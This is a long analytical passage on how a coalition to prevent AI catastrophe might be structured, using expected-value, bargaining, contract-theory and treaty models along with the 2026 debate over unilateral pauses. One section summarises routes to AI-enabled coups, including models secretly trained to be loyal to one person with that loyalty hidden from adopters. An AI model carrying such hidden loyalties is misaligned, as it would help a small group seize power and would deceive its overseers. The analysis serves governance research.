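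MacAskill's *Better Futures* puts the question in terms of two numbers, which correspond to *P* and *K* in *Beyond Existential Risk*. Surviving, or *S*, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing, or *F*, is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, as a fraction of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. The expected value of the future is then *S* × *F*. MacAskill thinks that *S* is above 0.8 and *F* below 0.1. If we start from exactly those figures, improvements have the following effects:

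| Change | *S* | *F* | *S* × *F* | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | – |
| Survival somewhat likelier | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Surviving future somewhat better | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Survival certain | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Surviving future the best feasible | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

An extra percentage point of *S* or *F* is worth more when the other is high. With these figures, an extra point of *F* is worth eight times as much as an extra point of *S*, and raising *F* to 100% is worth 36 times as much as raising *S* to 100%. MacAskill adds that a world that needs saving from extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future is likely to be worse than average even if it survives.

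These ratios depend on *F* being low, which partly reflects a demanding standard. MacAskill defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and he thinks a world like ours without its most glaring flaws might fall far short of it. Someone content with such a world might put *F* at 0.7. A point of *F* would then be worth about 1.1 times as much as a point of *S*.

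The best reply is about tractability, meaning how much progress a given amount of work produces. If a year's work could raise *S* by one point but *F* by only a twentieth of a point, working on survival would do more good even on MacAskill's figures. Engineers know how to test whether a model will help to make a pathogen, but hardly anyone knows how to make the far future morally better. MacAskill also considers tractability the strongest argument against his position, and because of it he claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

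Some people also reply that survival comes first because nothing else is possible without it. This is true, but the model already accounts for it, since *S* × *F* is zero whenever *S* is zero. To justify leaving *F* until later, they would have to show that nobody will make an irreversible choice about *F* in the meantime.

A further difficulty with *F* is that a coalition's members measure it differently. An American and a Chinese official might agree on the chance of extinction but disagree completely about which surviving world is better. So they have a good reason to work together on *S* and pursue *F* separately. MacAskill's argument gives them no reason to stop, as long as their joint work on *S* doesn't reduce *F*.

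A goal of only avoiding catastrophe might leave power unchecked if the plan that looks safest puts one party in charge. Suppose that giving a single company control of advanced AI would raise *S*, the chance of survival, from 0.8 to 0.9. Anyone who expected the company's rule to make the surviving future more than about 11% worse would have reason to reject the plan, because 0.9 × 0.89 is about 0.8. This threshold is the same whether *F*, the value of the future if we survive, starts at 0.1 or at 0.7. Two officials who disagree about what a good future looks like could therefore both reject the plan.

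### Who decides what is safe

Avoiding catastrophe requires someone to judge which AI systems are dangerous and how much risk is worth taking. Well-informed people disagree about both, and a catastrophe-only goal doesn't determine whose judgment should prevail. The decision therefore goes to whoever can act on it, which at present mostly means the companies that build AI. In contract theory terms, they hold the residual control rights, the right to decide whatever an agreement leaves open.

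The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson raised a version of this objection in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023. They observed that large companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while they cut the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They argued that purely technical research could not answer the critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions around it, could limit both present and future dangers. If they are right, a company that promises to prevent catastrophe by technical means has already decided what kind of problem catastrophe is, and therefore which experts should solve it.

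In the autumn of 2026, two writers disagreed about what a company should do if it believes its own technology could end the world. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) criticized a position he named "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", which holds that companies that take the danger seriously must stop building advanced AI at once, and their employees must quit, whatever competitors do.

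Alexander compares two plans. Plan A is a global pause in AI development, ideally lasting decades, during which researchers could work on aligning AI systems with human goals. Plan C applies if nobody manages to arrange a global pause. The leading companies that care about alignment would pause development together for as long as their lead over less careful rivals lasted. If they were six months ahead, they would have six months to study systems on the brink of superintelligence, and would release one they hoped was safe just before the others caught up.

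He calls Plan C dangerous and prefers Plan A. But he doubts that a global pause will happen, and wants careful companies to be ready if it doesn't. He objects that advocates of stopping unilaterally would give up the careful companies' lead for at most a tiny increase in the chance of a pause.

In late November, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published a reply titled *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026). He compares Plan C with a belligerent social-media post by an American technology entrepreneur. He says the tone is quite different but the reasoning is basically the same: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it before the bad guys do.

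Buterin bases his objection on Alexander's earlier writing. Alexander had praised reasoned debate as an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anybody. Plan C fails this standard because a company that wrongly believes it is virtuous will find the plan just as convincing as a company that is right about its virtue. Buterin suggests that in the average human conflict both sides may have good grounds for believing they are right. If so, a party that imposes its own idea of justice on others is hard to distinguish from a selfish one. He attributes Plan C to a shift among AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking, although he claims only medium confidence in any of this.

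The strongest defense of Alexander is that a company doesn't return the decision to the public by refusing to make it. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Nicholas Decker (2026) argues that precautions require money and time, so a company can take them only if it has a lead and some market power. He thinks that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The public would have no more say than before, and the people making the decision would be less careful. The AI company Mechanize sponsored Decker's post, though he says his views are independent of it.

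However, companies have options besides racing and stopping for good. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its research on more capable systems, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its pause does not lead others to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees with Alexander that people should pursue Plan A while preparing for its failure. But he expects reasonable versions of a unilateral stop to improve the odds even if no global pause follows, and he rejects the excuse that someone else would build dangerous AI anyway.

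A simple calculation illustrates their disagreement. Let *p* be the chance of a global pause, *a* the chance of survival with one and *c* the chance of survival without one. The overall chance of survival is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*. If *p* is 0.2, *a* is 0.95 and *c* is 0.7, the total is 0.75. These inputs are invented, but the total matches the 25% chance of doom that Alexander gave in an exchange Mowshowitz reproduces. If careful companies stop, and this raises *p* only to 0.25 and lowers *c* to 0.6, the chance of survival falls, as Alexander fears, to about 0.69. If their stopping instead raises *p* to 0.4 and lowers *c* only to 0.68, the chance of survival rises to about 0.79. Irving's conditional pause is meant to raise *p* without lowering *c* much.

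Buterin's objection is that the formula omits who made the choice and whether anyone else consented to it. His objection does not depend on any of these numbers. Both writers could sign a statement that advanced AI must not cause a catastrophe, but the statement would not help them decide whether one company may gamble on everyone's behalf.

Alexander's defense also barely covers what happens after a company succeeds. Somebody would then have to decide what the superintelligence should do, and for whom. In *AI #197*, his newsletter of early December 2026, Mowshowitz reports that people have only recently begun to discuss this seriously. Many of them oppose handing the future over to AI systems, but he expects strong pressure to do so and thinks all the known alternatives look even worse in some way. The company that carried out Plan C would face this choice with a large head start over anyone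 who might want to influence it.

The shared goal of avoiding catastrophe also settles very little about who has the power to stop a company. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, describes a leaked draft of a federal bill that he says Anthropic had been quietly promoting. Under the draft, the government could halt a model's training only if the commerce secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single court in Washington. The government would have to prove that the danger was imminent and that no milder measure would work, and the order would lapse after 45 days. The draft would also stop US states from requiring companies to publish their safety plans or undergo independent evaluation. Wiblin criticizes the draft but acknowledges that the White House would keep other tools, such as export controls. If his account is accurate, a company that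 warns loudly about catastrophe promoted rules that would make it very hard for the government to overrule that company.

### Power as the common cause of harm

Some people who want ethicists and safety researchers to work together think they should unite against corporate power instead of catastrophe. They argue that a few companies decide what AI to build and release, with almost no oversight, although the consequences fall on everyone. They see those decisions as the source of both the harms that ethicists study and the disasters that safety researchers fear. So they think a coalition should try to make the companies accountable, which doesn't require its members to agree on which harm is worst.

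Coalition members would not need to agree on how capable AI is. If current systems are crude imitators of human text, companies are already hurting people by giving these systems jobs they can't do properly, and would do far more harm by connecting them to nuclear weapons. If the systems are close to superintelligence, the same companies are risking everyone's lives. Either way, members could support slower research, more public scrutiny, legal liability for harmful output and stricter enforcement of competition law. Ethicists who would not sign a statement about extinction could join on these terms.

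Some evidence also suggests that people who focus on catastrophe have been slow to confront the powerful. The essay *What just happened?* criticizes the AI alignment community for being unwilling to challenge power structures, and above all for not criticizing AI companies until recently. It describes a "pragmatic" camp whose members accepted arguments about the best consequences for humanity and almost never objected when others misused those arguments. This is only one essay's account, and it can't show that the focus on catastrophe caused the silence. Researchers might also have kept quiet because they hoped to influence the companies from within or to work for them.

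The weak point of the argument is the premise that all the harms have one cause. Even if every AI company became accountable, a public laboratory under democratic control could still make a technical mistake and lose control of a superintelligence, and a terrorist could still use a freely available model to develop a weapon.

People who agree that concentrated power is the problem can disagree about the remedy. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, calls concentration of power the greatest risk. He wants companies to compete and to release many of their models openly, so that people can defend themselves with AI and use one company's systems to check another's. Many safety researchers would prefer a few tightly controlled models, and some campaigners against corporate power want to stop AI research altogether. Naam and these campaigners could unite against a monopoly, but he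 would want wider access to systems that they don't want anyone to build.

Naam says he would reconsider if he really believed that an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction, so even he can't entirely set aside the question of catastrophe. A coalition against corporate power would eventually have to take a view on that question too, because whether to spread powerful AI widely depends on how dangerous it is.

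The argument about power is much stronger when AI systems do exactly what their owners want. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. They argue that advanced AI could replace these people, which would remove the main obstacle to seizing power.

Davidson and his coauthors describe several routes to a coup. A head of state might fill the armed forces and civil service with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company might secretly train its models to serve him, and that loyalty could stay hidden while governments and armies adopted them. Or a few people might have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, cyberattacks or designing weapons.

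None of these routes requires an AI system to disobey its owner, and progress in making systems obedient could help a head of state who wanted personal loyalty. A coalition that counted only extinction and loss of control as catastrophes could therefore achieve all its goals, and a small group could still take over the world.

Supporters of a thin goal can answer that a coalition is free to list AI-enabled coups among its catastrophes. Some of the policies it would already need would also help prevent coups. Auditors use many of the same methods to look for a model's secret loyalty to a person as they do to look for a misaligned goal, and strict control over who can alter a model protects against both spies and people plotting a coup. But preventing coups sometimes conflicts with preventing other catastrophes. For example, a single, secretive government project might avoid the dangers of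 a race while giving its leaders the sole access that a coup requires. A coalition that had never discussed coups would probably overlook this risk.

### Agreement on a word

A coalition might also fail to restrain power because its members never agreed on what they were against. Critch developed his idea of a conflationary alliance from conversations about a different word, "consciousness". In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, Critch (2023) recalls asking dozens of people, mostly academics, what they meant by the word and pressing them, often for an hour or more, to describe the process they noticed in their own minds.

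He lists seventeen different answers from about thirty of these conversations, including introspection, being awake, feeling pleasure and pain, a sense of purpose, and knowing where one's limbs are. Most people were surprised to hear what the others had said. But nearly all of them valued whatever they meant by consciousness, so they could agree that conscious beings matter morally.

An alliance built around a conflated term is large because its members mean different things by it. If they defined the term precisely, they would split into smaller groups, each devoted to a different thing. Alliances that discourage precision therefore tend to last longer than those that encourage it, even if nobody intends this and people are only following habit. Critch suggested that "safety" and "alignment" might also be heavily conflated, but did not argue the point.

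He admits that his evidence is thin, since he conducted the interviews informally and reported the results from memory. One reader praised the concept and recommended the essay, but thought it did not argue especially well that such an alliance exists around consciousness. The interviews do support the more modest claim that people can use an important word for years without noticing that others mean something else by it.

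The objection, as applied to AI, is that people join a catastrophe-only coalition with different catastrophes in mind, and the coalition leaves the word vague because it would lose some of them if it specified which ones it meant to prevent. Somebody then has to decide whether a disputed case counts, and the most powerful member is best placed to impose its answer. For example, a company that had quietly taken control could claim that the coalition had succeeded because nobody had died.

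Sunstein's judges would still release the demonstrator if each fully explained her reasons to the others. A conflationary alliance, by contrast, would shrink if its members explained their aims, because they share a slogan but want different things.

Suppose a safety researcher who fears extinction and a trade unionist who fears mass unemployment agree only to "prevent an AI catastrophe". When companies replace half the workforce, the unionist will expect the coalition to act, and the researcher will tell him that the coalition was never meant to address unemployment. If they had agreed instead to inspect large AI models, their agreement would have survived this dispute.

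A coalition can answer that "catastrophe" is a much less confused term than "consciousness". Critch's seventeen answers may have no example in common, but almost everyone counts human extinction as a catastrophe, so members can rely on one another at least in that case. They may also know that they disagree about other cases and have decided to leave those for later, which is risky but doesn't mean they have misunderstood one another.

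The reply is sound for extinction, but the members disagree about rule by a small group, so the objection still has force on the question of power. Critch's way of handling arguments about consciousness suggests a remedy. He asks people to talk instead about "intrinsically valued cognition" or "formidable intelligence". A coalition could likewise replace "catastrophe" with a list, such as human extinction, irreversible loss of control over AI, and permanent rule by one company or government. The coalition would lose some members, but it would learn which ones disagreed before it had to rely on them.

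### A minimum that bars domination

The parties could take a middle position between a catastrophe-only goal and a full program for sharing power. They would keep their agreement short but add one rule that no company, government or individual may use AI to gain power over others who can neither check nor reverse it.

This addition would answer much of the critics' argument. It would rule out the most worrying ways of raising *S* at the expense of *F*, without requiring anyone to agree on what a good future is. A company could still build AI that it sincerely believed was safe, but it could not keep sole control of a system powerful enough to overrule everyone else. Coups would count as failures of the agreement, and members could no longer argue that it didn't cover rule by one party. The prohibition would do much less to address ethicists' concerns about biased hiring systems or exploited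 workers, since companies can cause those harms without dominating anybody in this sense.

Most parties would also have a selfish reason to accept the prohibition. If nobody knows which country or company will build superintelligence first, each faces some risk of living under a rival, and the prohibition would protect them all from that risk. But a party that pulled far ahead would lose this reason, so the prohibition does badly on Rawls's test of whether an agreement survives a shift in power. It would have to be put into practice, through inspections or shared control of computing power, while the parties were still evenly matched. A government that already expects to win might refuse from the start, and the US Defense Department's promise of dominance suggests this is a real obstacle.

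Enforcement also poses a problem, because anyone strong enough to stop a would-be ruler might be strong enough to become one. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of a world government. They would rather spread power over AI, and they suggest that major treaties should expire unless the parties renew them. Rival governments could use such a treaty to inspect one another's projects without creating a permanent authority above them. But an arrangement with many vetoes may respond slowly to an AI system that is out of control.

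The parties would also need a workable definition of domination. The company with the best model does not dominate anyone if its customers can switch to a competitor and a court can order it to stop. It begins to dominate when others can no longer refuse its demands, remove its leaders or build an alternative. These conditions come in degrees, and a company's domination might become irreversible before its rivals could prove it. But inspectors could look for warning signs, such as a model that one executive can instruct without leaving a record, or a company using far more capable systems than it lets others use.

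MacAskill's viatopia goes considerably further, since its purpose is to put society on track for a near-best future. In Forethought's *Viatopia*, he compares humanity to travelers lost in the wilderness who may not know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

He wants to avoid two opposite mistakes. One is to choose an ideal society and aim for it, as utopians do, although later generations have usually found such ideals appalling. The other is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time without any larger aim, which gives no guidance about whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom. A catastrophe-only goal has a similar limitation.

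To decide what viatopia should contain, MacAskill adapts Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things rational people want whatever else they want. For a society, these include safety, wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to gain from trade. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many possible futures open, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and making these arrangements hard to overturn.

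His provisional list doesn't explicitly forbid rule by one party. Domination would usually be incompatible with viatopia because it would close off possible futures. But a wise and tolerant ruler might conceivably keep every option open and arrange excellent public debates. The list doesn't clearly exclude such a ruler, whereas the prohibition on domination does, because everyone else would depend on her staying wise and tolerant.

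In most other respects the prohibition is easier to satisfy. Half a dozen dictatorships, each too strong for the others to conquer, would comply with it even if they were poor, ignorant and hostile to debate. That world would be far from viatopia, and the people living under those governments would benefit little. But because the prohibition is easier to satisfy, it could attract more signatories. An authoritarian government that could never accept viatopia might readily agree that no foreign company or rival state should rule the world.

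## Bargaining and contract models of a thin agreement

A party normally signs an agreement only if it expects to do better with it than without it. Bargaining theorists call the outcome a party gets without an agreement its disagreement point. A party that would do well without a deal can turn down a poor offer, while one that faces ruin has to accept it. Bargaining over AI catastrophe is unusual because even the strongest party may face ruin.

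### Three parties and three plans

Suppose three countries or companies, A, B and C, all want to avoid an AI catastrophe, and A leads in AI. They can choose among three plans. The numbers that follow are invented.

If A, B and C race, each builds superintelligence as fast as it can. Humanity then has a 70% chance of survival, and each party values the surviving world at 0.5, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best future that party can hope for is worth 1. Under sole control, B and C give up their own projects and A proceeds carefully alone, which raises the chance of survival to 90%. But A can then arrange the world as it likes, so A values the surviving world at 1 and the others value it at 0.2. Under shared control, the three run one project together. Joint decisions take a little longer, so the chance of survival is 88%. A and B each value the surviving world at 0.6, and C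 values it at 0.7.

Each party's expected value is the chance of survival multiplied by the value it puts on the surviving world. MacAskill likewise multiplies surviving by flourishing, but here each party has its own idea of flourishing.

| Plan | Chance of survival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 70% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Sole control by A | 90% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Shared control | 88% | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.616 |

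Racing is the disagreement point, because it is what happens if the parties fail to agree.

A coalition whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe should choose sole control, the safest plan. But B and C would rather race, because they would get 0.35 from racing and only 0.18 from sole control. If the coalition insists on sole control, they leave, and the chance of survival drops to 70%, the lowest of any option. Shared control would give everyone more than racing and is only two percentage points less safe than sole control.

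Supporters of a thin goal can fix this by telling the coalition to choose the safest plan that every member would accept, which is shared control. The goal still doesn't mention power, but the members have to discuss it, because nobody can work out what B and C will accept without asking how they would fare under each plan.

A could also try to buy their consent. If the parties could transfer value like money, B and C would each need another 0.17 to be as well off under sole control as they are when racing. A could pay them both and keep 0.56, which is more than it gets from shared control. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty rests on a similar exchange. However, payment might not be enough. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* notes that a few rich countries and China do most AI development, so other nations could come to rely on foreign systems they have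 little influence over, and that some advocates want these nations to get help building their own AI capabilities. If B cares mainly about its independence, A can satisfy it only by giving up some control. A would also have to make at least part of the payment after it had taken control, when B and C could no longer force it to pay.

The example assumes that a race is equally good for everybody, which overstates its value to B and C. A is the leader and most likely to win, so suppose A values the surviving world after a race at 0.8 and the others value it at 0.35. A then gets 0.56 from racing and would refuse shared control, while B and C get 0.245 and would still refuse sole control. No plan on the list is acceptable to all three. B and C could get A to accept shared control by giving it a larger share of the joint project, worth 0.64 to A instead of 0.6. A can demand this because a race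 is less bad for it than for B and C.

### How a graver danger changes the terms

In the original example, B and C can refuse sole control by A because racing isn't dangerous enough to make them accept it. The next table shows what happens to B as racing becomes more dangerous, if sole control by A still offers a 90% chance of survival. The last column gives the minimum value B must place on a world that survives under A's rule to prefer that rule to a race.

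| Chance of survival in a race | B's expected value from racing | Least B would accept under A's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 36% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Below 36%, B and C get less from racing than from A having sole control, so they accept A's control. At 20%, A could cut the value it leaves them from 0.2 to just over 0.11 and they would still sign. Greater danger therefore makes agreement easier to reach, but it also lets A offer the weaker parties worse terms.

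Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, found a similar pattern in a formal model of a treaty on a problem such as pollution. In one example, four countries would each like to emit 1 unit, a fifth would like to emit 2, and each wants the others to emit nothing. Without a treaty, the fifth country suffers least because it receives the least pollution from the others. It therefore gets the best terms and cuts its emissions by only about a third. The country that proposes the treaty cuts by about half, and the other three cut by 89%.

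Safety advocates who persuade governments that a race would probably kill everyone improve the chance of an agreement, but they also weaken the bargaining position of any party that was relying on its ability to race. The leader has a reason to exaggerate the danger of racing, and the others have a reason to play it down. They may also be unable to check one another's claims. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that outsiders can estimate the size of a rival's data centers from satellite images, but can't easily tell which algorithms run there or how capable the resulting systems are.

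But A would die in a failed race too. The weaker parties are stuck with the worst terms only if A can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose a race offers a 30% chance of survival, so each party gets 0.15 from it. If B and C threaten to race unless A shares control, A loses 0.378 by refusing. If A threatens to race unless they accept its rule, they lose only 0.03 each by refusing. On these numbers, B and C have much less to lose by holding out, so A might well give in.

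If neither side gives in, they race. This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that each driver has a reason to commit first, by visibly throwing out his steering wheel, and that AI systems or their overseers may be tempted to make similar commitments. If both sides did this at once, they would be committed to a race that neither wanted.

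Drafting the agreement can also be an advantage. When all five countries in Gilligan's model are identical, the proposer cuts its emissions by about half and the others cut theirs by three quarters. If the leading company or country writes the first draft of an AI agreement, the other members may concede more than they realize.

B and C could protect themselves by adding the prohibition on domination to the agreement. This would rule out sole control, so they would get shared control however dangerous racing became. With the original values, A would still have a reason to sign, because it gets 0.528 from shared control and only 0.5 from a race that is certain to be safe. However, B and C have the most leverage to demand this clause while racing still looks fairly safe, which is also when all three feel the least need for an agreement.

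The example assumes that the parties agree on the odds. In practice they don't, and a party that considers its own systems safe may put the chance of surviving a race much higher than its rivals do. The example also treats each party as one person. A government may care more about staying in office than about its citizens' prospects, and a minister who expects a good position under A's rule might accept terms that would be terrible for his country.

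### Who decides what the agreement leaves out

Even if A, B and C agreed on shared control, they couldn't list in advance every decision they would have to make about superintelligence. Firms face the same problem when they write contracts. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, a 1986 paper by the economists Grossman and Hart, distinguishes specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. When listing every right over an asset would cost too much, it may be best for one party to buy all the residual rights. Grossman and Hart define ownership as the purchase of these rights.

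Suppose a printer agrees to print a publisher's books for ten years under a contract that doesn't mention color. When the publisher wants a color edition, the printer can refuse to run the press until the publisher pays more. If the publisher owned the press, it could hire someone else to run it. As Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) explains, an owner has the right to refuse to trade unless an earlier contract says otherwise. The parties have to bargain again whenever something unforeseen happens, and the owner bargains from a stronger position, according to UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016). A publisher that doesn't own the press expects this and may spend less on preparing books for it, because the printer could later demand a share of the earnings. Giving the residual rights to one party takes them from the other, which then has less reason to invest.

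Hart and John Moore extended the theory in 1990 by separating human assets, such as a worker's skill, from non-human ones, such as machines. Partners who leave a law firm take their skill with them, while workers who leave a factory can't take its machines. According to the biography of Hart in *The Nobel Prize* (2025), the theory implies that a firm without significant non-human assets may be rather flimsy. AI systems that replaced lawyers, engineers and soldiers would turn their skills into an asset that the developer owns and can't lose through resignations. Residual control rights over such an asset would be worth far more than rights over an ordinary company, whose owner has to keep its staff.

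Suppose the three parties in the example agree to shared control but don't specify who will settle questions the agreement doesn't cover, and suppose A houses the computers. There is an even chance that a major unforeseen question arises, such as whether AI systems should command the police. If one does, A settles it in its own favor, and A, B and C value the result as they would value sole control by A, at 1, 0.2 and 0.2 respectively. B's expected value is now 0.88 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.352, barely more than the 0.35 it would get from racing. If the chance of an unforeseen question were above about 51%, B would do better to race. C's expected value falls to 0.396, and A's rises to 0.704.

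A clause that gave such questions to a joint board could restore the original values of 0.528, 0.528 and 0.616. As with Bajgar and Horenovsky's adjudicating body, the parties wouldn't have to agree in advance on what the board should decide, but they would have to agree on the voting rule. If two votes out of three were enough, B and C could take from A what they feared A would take from them, so A would probably insist on a veto. To exercise its residual rights, the board would also need some physical control, such as keys without which the system can't run.

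Vetoes can slow the response to a dangerous system, but with these numbers B would want the clause even if it reduced the chance of survival from 88% to 59%, because B would still get 0.354. This partly supports the objection that weaker parties' demands for a say can endanger everyone. A coalition could reduce this danger by letting any one member halt the system and requiring all three to agree before anyone restarts it.

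Grossman and Hart's theory doesn't automatically favor shared control either. It favors giving control to one party when that would raise productivity more than the other party's loss of control would lower it. If A's safety researchers contribute most to survival and would work less well under a board, the theory could support leaving the residual rights with A. But B and C also contribute by shutting down their own projects, opening their laboratories to inspectors and perhaps supplying chips, none of which they can easily take back. If A alone will decide what happens later, they have good reason to contribute less now.

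The theory also relies on conditions that an AI agreement may lack. It assumes that courts protect ownership, so the printer can't seize the publisher's offices. It treats residual rights as something one party buys from another, whereas B and C never sold A the power to decide their future. It also assumes the publisher can look for another printer, but people who dislike how A uses a superintelligence may have nowhere else to go, and if A's first decision is irreversible, they won't get another chance to bargain.

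### Broad agreements and deep ones

Supporters of thin goals expect them to attract more members. Political scientists have long debated a related claim, that agreements with more members achieve less. They call an agreement's number of members its breadth. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measure an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

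An agreement's depth, or how much it requires members to change what they do, is distinct from its thickness, or how much they must agree on. A worldwide halt to work on superintelligence would serve a thin goal but be extremely deep, because some of the world's richest companies would have to abandon their main ambition. A declaration listing dozens of rights and benefits could be thick but shallow if nobody had to change anything. Evidence that deep agreements attract few members is therefore not evidence that thick agreements do.

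Some scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties, with little need for punishment. Downs and colleagues, replying to them, suspected that this was because the treaties required so little. In their analogy, a school board member finds that school orchestras make no more mistakes in concerts in districts that have cut rehearsals, and she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the under-rehearsed orchestras may have switched to easier music.

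They illustrate the point with a model of two countries that would each charge a tariff of 100% without a treaty. Each gains in the short run by cheating, and as the agreed tariff cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The countries deter cheating by threatening to suspend cooperation for a time. A threat to suspend it for two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5%. Even if they threaten to end cooperation forever, the largest cut they can sustain is about 37%.

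The arms treaties that Downs and colleagues reviewed are mostly consistent with this. The SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union reduced the number of missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Later treaties, which made large cuts without enforcement provisions, fit less well. Downs and colleagues argue that these treaties may have required less change than they appear to, because the Soviet political system was collapsing. That may be right, but a treaty's depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what states would have done without it.

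A pledge that AI must not cause a catastrophe is a shallow agreement, because a company can sign it and carry on exactly as before. Perfect compliance with it would be no evidence that the signatories would also comply with a pause. A pause would be a deep agreement, which on this model needs a strong threat of punishment. Such threats are less reliable for AI than for trade. Countries can respond to a partner that cheats on tariffs by raising their own the following year, but they may no longer be able to punish one that has secretly built superintelligence.

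Downs and colleagues claimed in a later paper that large agreements tend to become deeper if they start with few members. Gilligan explains their reasoning with an example of eleven states, ranked from most to least eager to cut pollution. If all eleven join and vote on one limit for everybody, they adopt the limit the sixth state prefers. If only the five most eager join, they adopt the limit the third state prefers, which is much stricter.

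He objects that many treaties don't set one limit for everybody. In his own model, each country can have a different limit, and the trade-off disappears. Total emissions in his example are 3.47 units when the heavy polluter stays out and 2.18 when it joins. The polluter makes only a modest cut, but the other countries benefit from it, so the country that proposes the treaty can ask them for deeper cuts in return, and most of them end up doing more.

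Gilligan's result suggests that a broad coalition could sometimes go well beyond what its least enthusiastic member would accept as a uniform rule, contrary to what many supporters of thin goals assume. A, B and C could accept different duties under one agreement. For example, A might admit inspectors and limit its largest training runs, while B and C promised not to build rival systems and received access to A's models in return.

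The result doesn't apply to AI questions where all the members have to live with the same outcome, as in the voting example, such as whether humanity goes extinct or whether anyone builds superintelligence. Gilligan also assumes that the treaty fails if any invited country rejects it. The heavy polluter in his example would be better off if the others signed without it, and it joins only because they won't. An AI company might similarly hope to keep building while its rivals paused. To get it to join, the rivals would have to refuse to pause without it, but it might not believe them if they thought a partial pause was better than none.

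Other work also suggests that the choice between breadth and depth depends on how an agreement is built:

- Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, find that offering every state the same deal wastes incentives on those that could comply cheaply, but negotiating separate deals multiplies the costs of bargaining. A coalition with a few major AI powers could manage separate terms more easily than one with 190 members.
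- Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that groups of states face the trade-off in their initial trade agreements, when their preferences differ most, but expect it to be absent in follow-up agreements.
- *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009) proves that, in its model, all countries can sustain a fully efficient climate agreement if they care enough about the future. A company that expects to win a race within two years may not be that patient.
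- Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that depth has several dimensions, so a single trade-off is too simple. An AI agreement could be very specific about inspections, for instance, and still leave the use of AI largely to its members.

### Promises from a party that will be stronger later

All three parties in the example prefer shared control to racing, but their agreement could fail if A will be far more powerful in two years than it is today. A could sign now, let B and C shut down their projects, and take sole control later. That would raise the value A places on a surviving world from 0.6 to 1, and B and C could not stop it.

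The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explained in 1995 why this could lead even well-informed and rational states to fight. Suppose A and B divide something worth 1 every year, and each counts next year's share as worth 90% of this year's. The whole future is then worth 10. If they fight, the winner takes everything and each side loses 0.4. B has an even chance of winning today, but only a 5% chance once A has superintelligence. (These numbers are also invented.)

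If B fights now, it can expect 5 − 0.4, or 4.6. An equal split forever would give each side 5, so both would prefer that to war. But once A has superintelligence, B can expect only 0.1 from fighting, so A can safely demand 99% of the total every year. The most A can do for B is give it everything in the first year. B would then get 1, plus about 0.09 from all later years. That is much less than 4.6, so B attacks now.

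In Fearon's notation, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, *c* is B's cost of war, and *δ* is the weight on next year's share. B attacks when *δp*₂ − *p*₁ is greater than *c*(1 − *δ*)². Here the left side is 0.355 and the right side is 0.004. Because *c* is multiplied by the small number (1 − *δ*)², the cost of war has to be enormous to stop B from attacking. A nuclear war might be costly enough. If it cost B more than 4, B would give in instead, and A would take everything after the first year.

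B attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects A to attack. A needn't be unusually greedy, and in the model both sides understand each other perfectly. Fearon gives the example of Russia before the First World War. Russia might have wished to promise Austria that it would not push too hard in the Balkans, but the promise would have been worthless because Austria would have had to tolerate a more aggressive policy once Russia was stronger. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive wars and in preemptive attacks, where each side wants to strike first.

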